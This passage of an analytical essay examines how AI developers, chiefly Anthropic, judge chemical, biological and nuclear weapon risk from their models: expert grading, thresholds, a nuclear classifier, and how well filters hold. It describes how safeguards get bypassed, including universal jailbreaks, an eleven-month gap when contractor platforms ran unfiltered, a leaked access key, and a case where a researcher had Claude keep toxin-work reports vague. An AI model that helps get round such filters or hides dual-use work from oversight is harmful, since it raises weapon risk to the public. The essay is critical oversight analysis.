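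But this kind of judgement has no known error rate. Anthropic has not published a test of how often its experts are right on cases with known answers. They could overestimate or underestimate the risk. The specialists who forecast the results of the eight-week laboratory trial, for example, expected AI to help far more than it did.

Anthropic could estimate the error rate by mixing in plans from older models and from world-leading specialists, without telling the graders which is which. If graders rated the specialists' plans clearly higher, their low ratings for a new model would be much stronger evidence that it falls short of those specialists. The exercise couldn't support a confident verdict if graders failed to distinguish the specialists' plans from the models'.

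Anthropic also picks the experts, or the contractors who find them, and presumably pays most of them, so an expert who wants more work may hesitate to deliver an unwelcome result. The published findings show no sign of this. Anthropic prominently reported the awkward result of the June crop exercise, and some experts rated the models highly. A more concrete problem is that the red teamers rated plans they had developed with the model. People may be too generous about their own plans, or blame the model for their own mistakes.

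Anthropic published the scales in September, so readers can now see what a 2 or a 3 means, but it gave no rule for turning the scores into a verdict. It did not say how many 4s would put a model over CB-2, or whether a strong result in the crop exercise could outweigh low marks from the red teamers. Without such a rule, two careful people could accept all the evidence and still reach different verdicts.

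### How OpenAI reached its verdict on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI seems to have relied more on test scores than Anthropic did when it placed GPT-6 Astra below Critical, since the model missed the required score on all four prediction tests for novel weapons. Outside experts influenced that decision mainly by helping OpenAI choose most of the required scores, while Anthropic's experts judged its model directly.

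That makes OpenAI's reasoning easier to check, because a reader can compare each score with the one required. But the required scores are still matters of opinion, and the tests are too narrow to reveal either the poor judgement that Anthropic's experts found or an unusual talent for planning. SecureBio's testing before the launch gave OpenAI an outside view of the model's biology skills. Anthropic did not report having one for Mythos 5.1.

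If a future OpenAI model passes all four tests, the company will face the same question Anthropic faced in June, whether the model can really do the work or is only good at the tests. It will probably need experts to help answer it.

### The verdict on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic ran larger exercises for Mythos 5.2 in November, according to passages from its model card that Mowshowitz quotes. The two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements, had 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in the first and 14 in the second thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people without it would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5.

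The model was clearly useful, but a team of specialists in bacterial viruses wrote the highest-rated report, and no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described the model's failures of judgement as "subtle yet pervasive". The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. The low feasibility scores support the verdict better than a list of faults does, because they measure how far the finished work fell short. But they may understate what the model could do, since teams also reported problems with the software and tools around it.

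Mowshowitz described Anthropic's method as gathering a lot of data "and then we vibe", though he thought it usually led to good decisions. Anthropic could answer much of this criticism by writing down, before the next exercise, which results would make it treat a model as CB-2. It might choose a feasibility score of 7 out of 10 from independent graders, or a finding that generalists match specialists in three fields. Any such threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and Anthropic could still depart from it if the experts found something unexpected, but it would then have to explain why.

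## Why is there so little about chemical and nuclear weapons?

Three chemists supplied nearly all the evidence about chemical weapons in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1. Every automated weapons test was about biology, and the card has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also tested the model on organic chemistry, but the card reports this only in the chapter on how useful the model is to scientists.

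The imbalance predates that card. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that it ran no chemical tests of its own on Claude Opus 4.5 because it prioritized biology. It relied on partners to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and published none of their findings on those three. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives findings for all four kinds of weapon. xAI has a section headed "CBRN", but the tests in it cover only biology and chemistry.

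| Model | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Automated tests, an expert trial and red teaming | Monitoring of use, but no tests by Anthropic | Government tests with unpublished results |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Automated tests, red teaming and outside testers | Automated tests, red teaming and outside testers | Written questions, red teaming and outside testers |
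| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Five public tests | One public test | Nothing |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Five automated tests | Monitoring and filters, but no dedicated red teaming | Nothing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Five automated tests, red teaming and a crop protection exercise | Red teaming by three chemists | Nothing |

### From CBRN to CB

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its analysis "for the time being". It said in a footnote that this was because materials limit those weapons more than knowledge does, and that it was still working closely with the US Department of Energy to make sure it modelled nuclear risk adequately.

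The thresholds became narrower too. In November 2025, Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CB-1 and CB-2 cover only chemical and biological weapons, so a model that greatly helped a science graduate to build a dirty bomb would now cross neither. A model that could automate a whole field of weapons research might still cross Anthropic's separate threshold for automated research, but that would take far more ability. The August risk report kept the narrower scope. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, lists the report's three threat models as misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

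Anthropic described the change as a choice of focus. It selects threats based on how much damage they would likely do, how clearly AI would add to them, whether history makes them plausible, and how little warning they would give. These criteria compare threats with each other, so a threat can rank low just because others are worse. In February, Anthropic did not rate radiological and nuclear risk at all.

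### Are materials the main obstacle?

For a small group that wants a nuclear bomb, the argument about materials is strong. The group would need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only states have ever produced, and a chatbot can't supply either.

The argument is weaker for a state that already has the material or the plant to make it. Engineering problems may then cause more of the delay, which a model might shorten. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, a digest of a WIRED article, quotes the reply that North Korea got the bomb without a chatbot's help. That shows a determined state can manage without AI, but not how many years AI would have saved it. Anthropic considered secret state programmes when it assessed novel biological weapons, so it would need a reason to leave them out of the nuclear case.

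Anthropic's footnote also applies the same argument to nuclear weapons and dirty bombs, although materials are a smaller obstacle to a dirty bomb. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, and some go missing. In 1987 scavengers took one from an abandoned clinic in the Brazilian city of Goiânia. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated. A better reason for giving dirty bombs low priority, which the footnote doesn't give, is that they would probably kill far fewer people than nuclear weapons.

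There is also some evidence that models can help with planning. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, the model met the criteria for material uplift only for radiological weapons. Participants wrote plans and did not have to obtain anything, so Anthropic could still be right about where real attackers get stuck. But the result is a reason to keep testing, and a model that helped people find or steal a radioactive source would directly undermine Anthropic's argument.

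Chemical weapons also require materials, and an international treaty restricts trade in many of the ingredients. Anthropic treated chemical weapons as limited more by knowledge than by materials, without publishing a comparison of the two obstacles.

### Would chemical attacks give a warning?

Anthropic gives lower priority to chemical weapons than to biological ones because, it argues, a chemical catastrophe would probably take many smaller attacks, which would alert the authorities.

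History supports the first part. In 1988 the Iraqi air force attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed an estimated 3,200 to 5,000 people. Even at the upper figure, it would take 1,400 such attacks to match the lowest estimate of COVID-19 deaths that Anthropic cites. Terrorists have done much less damage than states. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, killed at least 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

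Whether a chemical attack counts as catastrophic depends on the definition. Anthropic uses the word for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. California's frontier AI law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would meet California's definition but probably not Anthropic's.

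The second part is doubtful. Aum Shinrikyo killed eight people with nerve gas in Matsumoto in June 1994. The police at first suspected a local resident, and the cult was still free to attack Tokyo nine months later. This is the best-known case of the sequence Anthropic describes, though one case doesn't prove that warnings usually fail. The argument also assumes that attacks come one after another from the same group. But a group could strike several places on one day, and if a model helped many unconnected people, catching one of them would not stop the rest.

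Both parts concern priority more than the size of the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a chemical attack that would kill 1,000 people, and a hundredth of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million. The extra expected deaths (deaths multiplied by the added probability) are 10 a year from the chemical attack and 1,000 from the pandemic. A company would be right to work on the pandemic first, but 10 expected deaths a year is not obviously a low risk.

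In February, Anthropic nevertheless gave known chemical and biological weapons a joint rating of "very low but not negligible". The caption of the supporting results table mentions both kinds of weapon, but the table lists only biological tests. The chemical part of the rating therefore depended mainly on the argument about scale and on safeguards. Anthropic pays outside hackers to break its filters, but the eight questions they had to get answered were all about biology.

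Anthropic has since gathered some chemical evidence, mainly from a ten-person trial of Mythos 5 and tests of Mythos 5.1 by three chemists. For Opus 5, Anthropic relied on monitoring and on filters that block high-priority chemical weapons content with no legitimate use. Those filters presumably let through a lot of chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses, since blocking it would hinder ordinary chemists.

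### What a company can publish about nuclear tests

A company can't test nuclear knowledge thoroughly on its own, because governments keep many of the correct answers secret. Since February 2024, Anthropic has had a formal partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the NNSA had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 and would later test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive.

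According to Briefly, Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that the company had put a model in a Top Secret environment for the first tests. The NNSA has tested successive models since then. Even Anthropic learns little about the results, because the agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance. Readers of a model card learn only that testing takes place, not whether the results were reassuring or alarming.

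Secrecy doesn't explain every gap, though. The nuclear risk section of the Opus 4.5 card describes the partnership in general terms and doesn't mention a test of Opus 4.5 itself. Without revealing anything about weapons, Anthropic could presumably say whether the NNSA tested that model, whether it did so before the launch, and whether the NNSA asked for changes.

OpenAI published more about its o1 model. It recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects, screened them for experience in industry and government, and gave them a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse requests. This kind of testing is less complete than the government's, but readers can see who did it and how.

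### The filter for nuclear questions

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a level of secrecy that allowed sharing, so it had to leave off any sign too secret to share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into those two groups.

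The classifier was awkward to test because the NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts from the agency's examples (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the process.

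Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73). In a set of 300, about 80 would be harmless. No false alarms in 80 prompts is a good result, but it is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

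Even a small false-alarm rate matters, because almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of a million such conversations are dangerous and the false-alarm rate is 1%. The classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous conversations but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

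In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. When Anthropic announced it in 2025, the classifier was experimental and monitored only part of Claude's traffic.

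The 96% figure measures how well a program recognises a type of conversation, not what Claude knows about nuclear weapons or how useful its answers would be.

### How other companies divide the weapons

OpenAI narrowed its focus before Anthropic did. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from late 2023, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one category. Of these, the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks only biological and chemical capabilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological risks among the "research categories", which could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking.

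According to The Decoder, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible to be tracked. Requiring a risk to be measurable is practical, since a company can't set a threshold for something it can't measure. But a company without access to nuclear secrets may be unable to measure nuclear risk well, so a serious danger could go untracked.

OpenAI's joint category helps with chemistry, because a model that reaches High on the biological tests gets the safeguards for both. But if a model were much better at chemistry than at biology, the biological tests might not reveal the danger.

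Google has one Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In red teaming of Gemini 3 Pro, Google found that the model's nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but added little to what is on the web. In the other three fields, the model mostly saved time. Outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Other outside testers found that its chemical and biological help saved time for people with technical training but sometimes left those with less training worse off.

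These summaries are brief, but they show that a company can publish a nuclear finding without giving away secrets. However, the single level for all these weapons makes the overall verdict harder to interpret. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold. Google then revised its framework, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new threshold. Google considers the revised framework better calibrated to real harm, but readers can't tell from one combined threshold how the change affected each type of weapon.

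xAI put most of its effort into biology, on the ground that biological weapons probably have the greatest potential for harm. On its one chemical test, a set of multiple-choice questions, Grok 4.20 scored 90% against a human baseline of 43%. xAI responded with filters for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. It published no radiological or nuclear test and no reason for leaving those weapons out.

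### What to infer from a missing section

A company may leave a type of weapon out of a model card because it ran no tests, because the results are secret, or because it thinks other dangers are more urgent. It may also cover that weapon in another document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

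Whatever the reason for the omission, a low-risk verdict does not cover a weapon the company did not assess. The omission is also not evidence of danger or a sign that specialists have settled the question. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that more than 100 experts met in California in April 2026 to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons.

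The limited coverage of nuclear weapons is fairly easy to defend in the case of small groups, because the materials are hard for them to get and government specialists are better placed to run the tests. The limited coverage of chemical weapons is harder to defend, because Anthropic includes them in its verdicts and has shown with Mythos 5 that it can run a chemical trial and publish a summary. Until it does so regularly and includes the scores, readers will have much less evidence for the chemical half of a "chemical and biological" verdict than for the biological half.

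## How much do claims about safeguards add?

For every model Anthropic treats as past CB-1, its verdict that the risk from known weapons is low depends on safeguards. Anthropic first explained these safeguards in detail in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. The plan had six parts: filters, later review of conversations, checks on users who need an exemption, rewards for reporting weaknesses, monitoring of places where weaknesses circulate, and quick repairs. Anthropic also tightened security for the model's weights.

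### How the safeguards fit together

The filters are smaller AI programs that read requests and answers in real time. Anthropic assumes that an attacker would need help over weeks or months, in which case the filters don't have to be perfect. If a filter misses one dangerous request in ten, an attacker who needs 50 answers would have to make about 500 requests. The filter would block about 450 of them, which gives the company many chances to notice the attacker.

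This works only if the misses occur at random. Somebody with a universal jailbreak needs only 50 requests and can make them without setting off an alarm. Anthropic therefore pays its largest rewards, up to $45,000 each, for reports of new universal jailbreaks. In February 2026 it reported that, on average, more than 100 hackers a month had taken part since May 2025.

Some customers can't do their work with the filters on, so Anthropic vets them by hand and exempts them. In February one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. American officials with Secret or Top Secret clearance could also use Claude without the filters on isolated government networks, and the only limit on their number was Anthropic's capacity to serve them. In November 2025 Anthropic stopped exempting whole organisations and began to exempt only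 employees who could show a need.

Anthropic thinks most attackers would find it difficult to steal the model weights, but it does not make that claim about sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers.

By February Anthropic had cut back one of the six parts, the later review of conversations, because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. This slightly weakens the argument about time, because an attacker who is blocked 450 times can keep trying unless a person or a program acts on the pattern.

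Mowshowitz doubts the assumption about time because he thinks an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, in which case a single conversation could make a substantial difference. Someone who needs one answer would get it through the leaky filter in the example after about ten tries.

### What outsiders can test

The table covers the safeguards Anthropic described in February for its more capable models.

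| Safeguard | What Anthropic disclosed | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | How they work in general, and that they change often | Approved hackers and government testers can attack them, and ordinary users notice false alarms |
| Exemptions | Approximate numbers and the two largest cases | Very little, because Anthropic redacted some of the details |
| Rewards for reported weaknesses | The rules, the top payment and the number of active hackers | Whether the rules look sensible, though Anthropic redacted some details |
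| Watch for published weaknesses and leaked access keys | That outside firms search for them, including on the dark web | Very little, because Anthropic redacted some of the details |
| Security of the weights | An overview and a list of notable controls | Whether the overview sounds adequate |
| A further section on safeguards | Only that it exists | Nothing |

Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the redactions, which is reasonable because a full account of the vetting would help somebody pass it. But readers have to take the redacted parts on trust. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment that used non-public material, covered automated research, not weapons.

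The filters get the most outside scrutiny, but it has limits. The paid hackers sign a non-disclosure agreement and may use their accounts only on Anthropic's eight biology questions, and a program judges how informative the answers are. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also attacks the filters. Based on Anthropic's August report, Mowshowitz thinks the institute is much more successful at finding new weaknesses than Anthropic's other sources. If so, a month in which the paid hackers find nothing is weaker evidence that the filters work than it seems, because a more skilled team might have got past them.

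All this testing shows how well a filter works when it is running. It can't show whether the filter is running everywhere.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's biological filters did not cover all of its traffic until April 2026. The company pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers, and it uses their feedback to improve the models. Anthropic disclosed in its 14 August risk report that the filters had not run on any traffic from the platforms these contractors use. The gap began in May 2025, when it first released a model that needed the filters. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

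The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have flagged conversations for review, so nobody could find a dangerous exchange later without going back to the raw transcripts. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Anthropic now says that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", and thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

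Anthropic then looked for misuse. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent and flag harmful biological content:

1. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
2. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems.
3. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming exercises.
4. Staff read all 62, and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

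They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either good or bad purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is decent evidence that nobody openly used the platforms to plan a weapon on a large scale, but weaker evidence about a careful individual. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, where a malicious request would be hardest to recognise because every request looks malicious. Finding all 30 harmless is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 34 concerning transcripts among the 378. The review also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations, since staff had no reason to open the others.

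Short conversations also provide only limited reassurance, because someone who needed help over a long period could have spread it across many of them. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges over the eleven months (133 million divided by 50,000).

The February risk report, published while the gap was still open, described the filters and exemptions without mentioning the contractors. In August Anthropic acknowledged that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and changed the February rating from "very low but not negligible" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

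Anthropic disclosed a second failure involving contractors. After an outside tip in April 2026, it confirmed that a few contractors had obtained an access key they should not have had and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and said nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. A fast response limits the harm once somebody reports a problem, but here the access had already lasted several weeks.

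### Two readings of the correction

One reading is that disclosure worked. Anthropic published how many people had unfiltered access and for how long, and lowered its assessment of its own past safety, when it could have fixed the setting without doing either. Mowshowitz, who had at first been sceptical of these reports, wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least this bad but would not have expected Anthropic to reveal them all. His opinion of the company improved moderately, provided that it hadn't left out the worst mistakes. Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The lack of such a report doesn't show that a company's safeguards have no gaps, because the company may not have looked for them.

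The other reading is that a confident verdict rested on an unchecked assumption. In February Anthropic counted its exempt users down to the last few hundred but missed a group of contractors about five times as large as all the commercial exemptions together. It had carefully vetted the users on its list but had never vetted these contractors, who were using the same models without filters. Outside readers could not have noticed the omission because none of the published evidence concerned the contractors.

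A route the company has overlooked can matter more than any weakness in the routes it studies. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attacker has a 1% chance of getting past the filters, a 1% chance of stealing the weights, and a 20% chance of getting in by a route the company hasn't listed. If the three are independent, his chance of succeeding by at least one of them is about 22%, but the company would calculate 2%. Making the filters ten times better would lower the true figure only to about 21%.

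Anthropic's openness is a good reason to believe the facts it reports, but not to assume that the list of routes is now complete. Anthropic doesn't think it is complete either. It closed the gap in April, yet in August it rated the current risk from these weapons as low, not very low. The February rating should have been "low" too, or should have come with a plain statement that Anthropic had not verified where its filters were running.

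Anthropic could verify this with fairly little effort by regularly sending harmless test messages, designed to trigger the filters, through every route to its models, including contractors' platforms and internal tools. It could then publish the share of traffic that the filters cover. Such tests would probably have exposed the gap within days. Readers could also compare the published share with the next verdict, and publishing it wouldn't reveal how the filters work.

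### Research that the filters let through

Attempted misuse gives another kind of evidence about safeguards. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for biological work that could also serve a weapons programme. In one case, according to WDBO (2026), someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

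In the first two cases the filters worked as intended. One involved a research group that probably had physical samples of the pathogens it studied, and whose work could produce the skills and materials for a more dangerous virus. The filters on the stronger models block that subject, so all of the group's conversations were with two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This supports the claim that filters reduce the help an attacker gets. But Anthropic can describe only the attempts it detected, so the cases don't show how often the filters fail.

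The other three cases went largely unhindered:

- A user had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application, in about an hour, for work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen its effects. The laboratory had links to a state.
- A researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a program for designing new compounds from them. The stated goal was painkillers and other medicines, but some of the compounds could have caused paralysis.
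- Another researcher redesigned several toxins on a computer, also mostly for medical purposes, as part of a national research programme. He or she told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

Anthropic built the filters to keep novices from making known weapons. By design, the filters let through this work by trained scientists, who were studying new compounds or ways to weaken a virus. The safeguards argument therefore covers a narrower danger than the phrase "biological safeguards" suggests.

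Anthropic could not tell what these people intended. Research into a medicine and research into a weapon can use the same methods at most stages, and a scientist may sincerely want a medicine while working for a state that wants a weapon. Some of the users hid their identity or location, but this doesn't settle what they intended, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in every country and someone in an excluded country would have had a reason to hide even if their project was harmless. Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on location, which did not require a finding about weapons.

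Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. Anthropic interpreted the five cases as evidence that researchers tied to such states regularly evade its access rules, not as evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude was making worse.

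CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) kept the word "possible". Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons, which Anthropic had not established. An outside specialist would have trouble determining whether they had, because the public has only Anthropic's summaries and not the conversations.

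### The cost of a broad filter

Developers can deal with uncertain intent by blocking the whole subject. Anthropic did almost that with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when its filter passed most biology questions to a less capable model, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. At first, even questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork triggered the filter.

On 7 August Anthropic replaced it with a narrower filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. If the new filter triggers on the right requests, at least that share of the old filter's fallbacks were unnecessary. Anthropic had expected many false alarms and accepted them because improving the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. That was a reasonable choice for a new model. People with everyday health questions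 got weaker answers for about two months, whereas too narrow a filter could have let the model help someone cause a catastrophe.

The safeguards still restrict the work of professional biologists. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional research or drug development. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. From the outside, that research would have looked much like the venom catalogue in the September cases.

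The 85% figure measures convenience, however. Judging safety requires knowing how many dangerous requests each version of the filter misses. Anthropic's only statement on this was that it had verified that the new filter "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research with both good and bad uses. Its August risk report doesn't answer the question because it covers only the period up to 15 July, before the change.

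Anthropic vets professionals and then gives them more access. It has set up a verification programme for life scientists, and in September it concluded that programmes for trusted users were the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities. It is probably right, since a person's employer and record can reveal things that a filter can't learn from the wording of a question. But each user who moves to a trusted programme leaves the filters, which are the safeguard outsiders can test best, for one whose details Anthropic largely keeps secret. Vetting is also no guarantee of safety, since the 50,000 contractors had been vetted too.

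## How does a test result become a probability of catastrophe?

Test scores are evidence of how much a model could help an attacker, and safeguards affect how many attackers get that help. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, a lab also has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would cause. Labs rarely publish these estimates, so readers of a model card usually go straight from the scores to a description of the risk such as "low".

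### The missing step as a formula

The extra deaths to expect from a model in a year are roughly

N × t × (p₁ − p₀) × D

- N is the number of people who have the background and money to make an attempt.
- t is the share of them who try in a given year.
- p₁ is the chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe if the attacker has the model, and p₀ is the chance without it.
- D is the number of people who die if the attempt succeeds.

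If the model also tempts more people to try, t differs too, and the formula becomes N × (t₁p₁ − t₀p₀) × D.

Tests and trials provide evidence only about the gap between p₁ and p₀, and only about part of it. In Anthropic's planning trial, for example, Claude Opus 4 added 38 points to the average score for a written plan, but nobody knows how to convert those points into an increase in the chance that an attack works.

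### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, gives a value for every term in the formula for one kind of attack. It covers a person or very small group who makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, and it excludes states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread. Anthropic cited the study in February 2026 as preliminary evidence that AI could materially raise the likelihood of attacks.

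Righetti imagines a future AI system with two test results. In the first, a randomised trial finds that the system raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory within three months by ten percentage points. In the second, graduates using the system write attack plans that a panel of national security specialists scores at an average of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in RAND's 2023 trial. The eight-week laboratory trial described earlier found no gain in completing its core tasks with mid-2025 models, so this is a scenario, not an estimate for any model on sale.

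The table gives Righetti's central estimates. Where there are two figures, the second is for the world with the imagined AI.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Good: American statistics, scaled up to the world |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% | Weak: experts disagree |
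| Share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% | Medium: no direct data |
| Number who would try in a year, per million able people | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 | Weak: experts disagree, and governments may hold secret data |

Righetti's results table labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the published totals make sense only if the row shows the share who get through.

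Without AI, the number of able science graduates is 20 million × 1% × 26% = 52,000. At 0.03 attempts per million able people per year, they would make one attempt about every 640 years. With AI, the number rises to 20 million × 11% × 26% = 572,000, and each is twice as likely to try, so they would make one attempt about every 29 years.

Adding the three groups gives a yearly chance of an attack of about 0.8% without AI and 5.7% with it. Righetti thinks one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti reports 0.15% and 1.05%, which come from 100,000 simulations that draw each input at random from its plausible range.

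An epidemic of this kind would kill an estimated 2.5 million people on average, based on natural outbreaks. Multiplying the reported probabilities by 2.5 million gives about 3,750 expected deaths a year without AI and 26,000 with it. Righetti's headline figures are lower, at 2,000 and 14,000, a difference of 12,000, because they are the medians of the simulations. Expected deaths are an average, which rises with the rare simulations in which tens of millions die, while a median barely changes. So 12,000 probably understates the increase that Righetti's assumptions imply.

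### How far the answer moves

The rise from 0.15% to about 1% depends on the ten extra percentage points of graduates and on three other assumptions. Righetti assumed that the AI would double the success rate of biology PhDs, multiply other people's success rate by ten, and make everyone without a PhD twice as willing to try. The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, using the central estimates.

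| Assumption | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.16% |
| Only the graduates become more successful in the laboratory | 0.47% |
| All three groups become more successful | 0.69% |
| People without PhDs also become more willing to try (Righetti's scenario) | 1.1% |
| Able graduates are as willing to try as able PhDs | 3.9% |

The trial result alone would therefore triple the risk, and the other assumptions bring the rise to sevenfold. Almost half the total increase comes from the guess that better odds would attract more attackers. That guess is reasonable, but no test of a model could confirm it.

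The last row changes Righetti's assumption about who is likely to attempt an attack. He assumes that an able PhD is ten times as likely to attempt one as an able graduate when neither has AI, and five times as likely when both do. If the two were equally likely, the risk with AI would be more than three times as high as in the main scenario. Someone who thinks biology training mostly attracts people who want to cure diseases might expect the graduates to be the more dangerous group.

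By contrast, the improvement in attack plans does not change the calculation. Better plans should help people get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, but the people who could make a virus only with AI's help would probably be less able than those who could do it alone. Righetti assumed that these two effects cancel out.

Righetti's 90% ranges for the yearly chance of an epidemic are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. The relative increase is a little more certain than the risk itself. If attackers are ten times rarer than Righetti thinks, both probabilities fall to a tenth, but AI still multiplies the risk by seven. A model like this is therefore more useful for judging whether AI greatly increases the risk than whether the risk is low.

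Six subject specialists and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, reviewed the work and entered their own figures. Their median estimates were a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and from 2,000 to 8,000 expected deaths. They worked within Righetti's framework, so the similar answers show that they found the inputs plausible but are weaker evidence about whether the framework is right.

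All these figures are for an AI system without safeguards. If filters and vetting kept nine out of ten would-be attackers from getting the system's help, the extra 12,000 deaths would fall to roughly 1,200. But the nine-in-ten figure is also a guess, and the eleven months in which Anthropic's contractors used its models without filters show how easily a company can misjudge it.

### Where the inputs come from

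The number of people is the best-supported input. Righetti started with American figures on degrees and household wealth, scaled them up using several measures of each country's income and research, and checked the result against a consultancy's private estimates.

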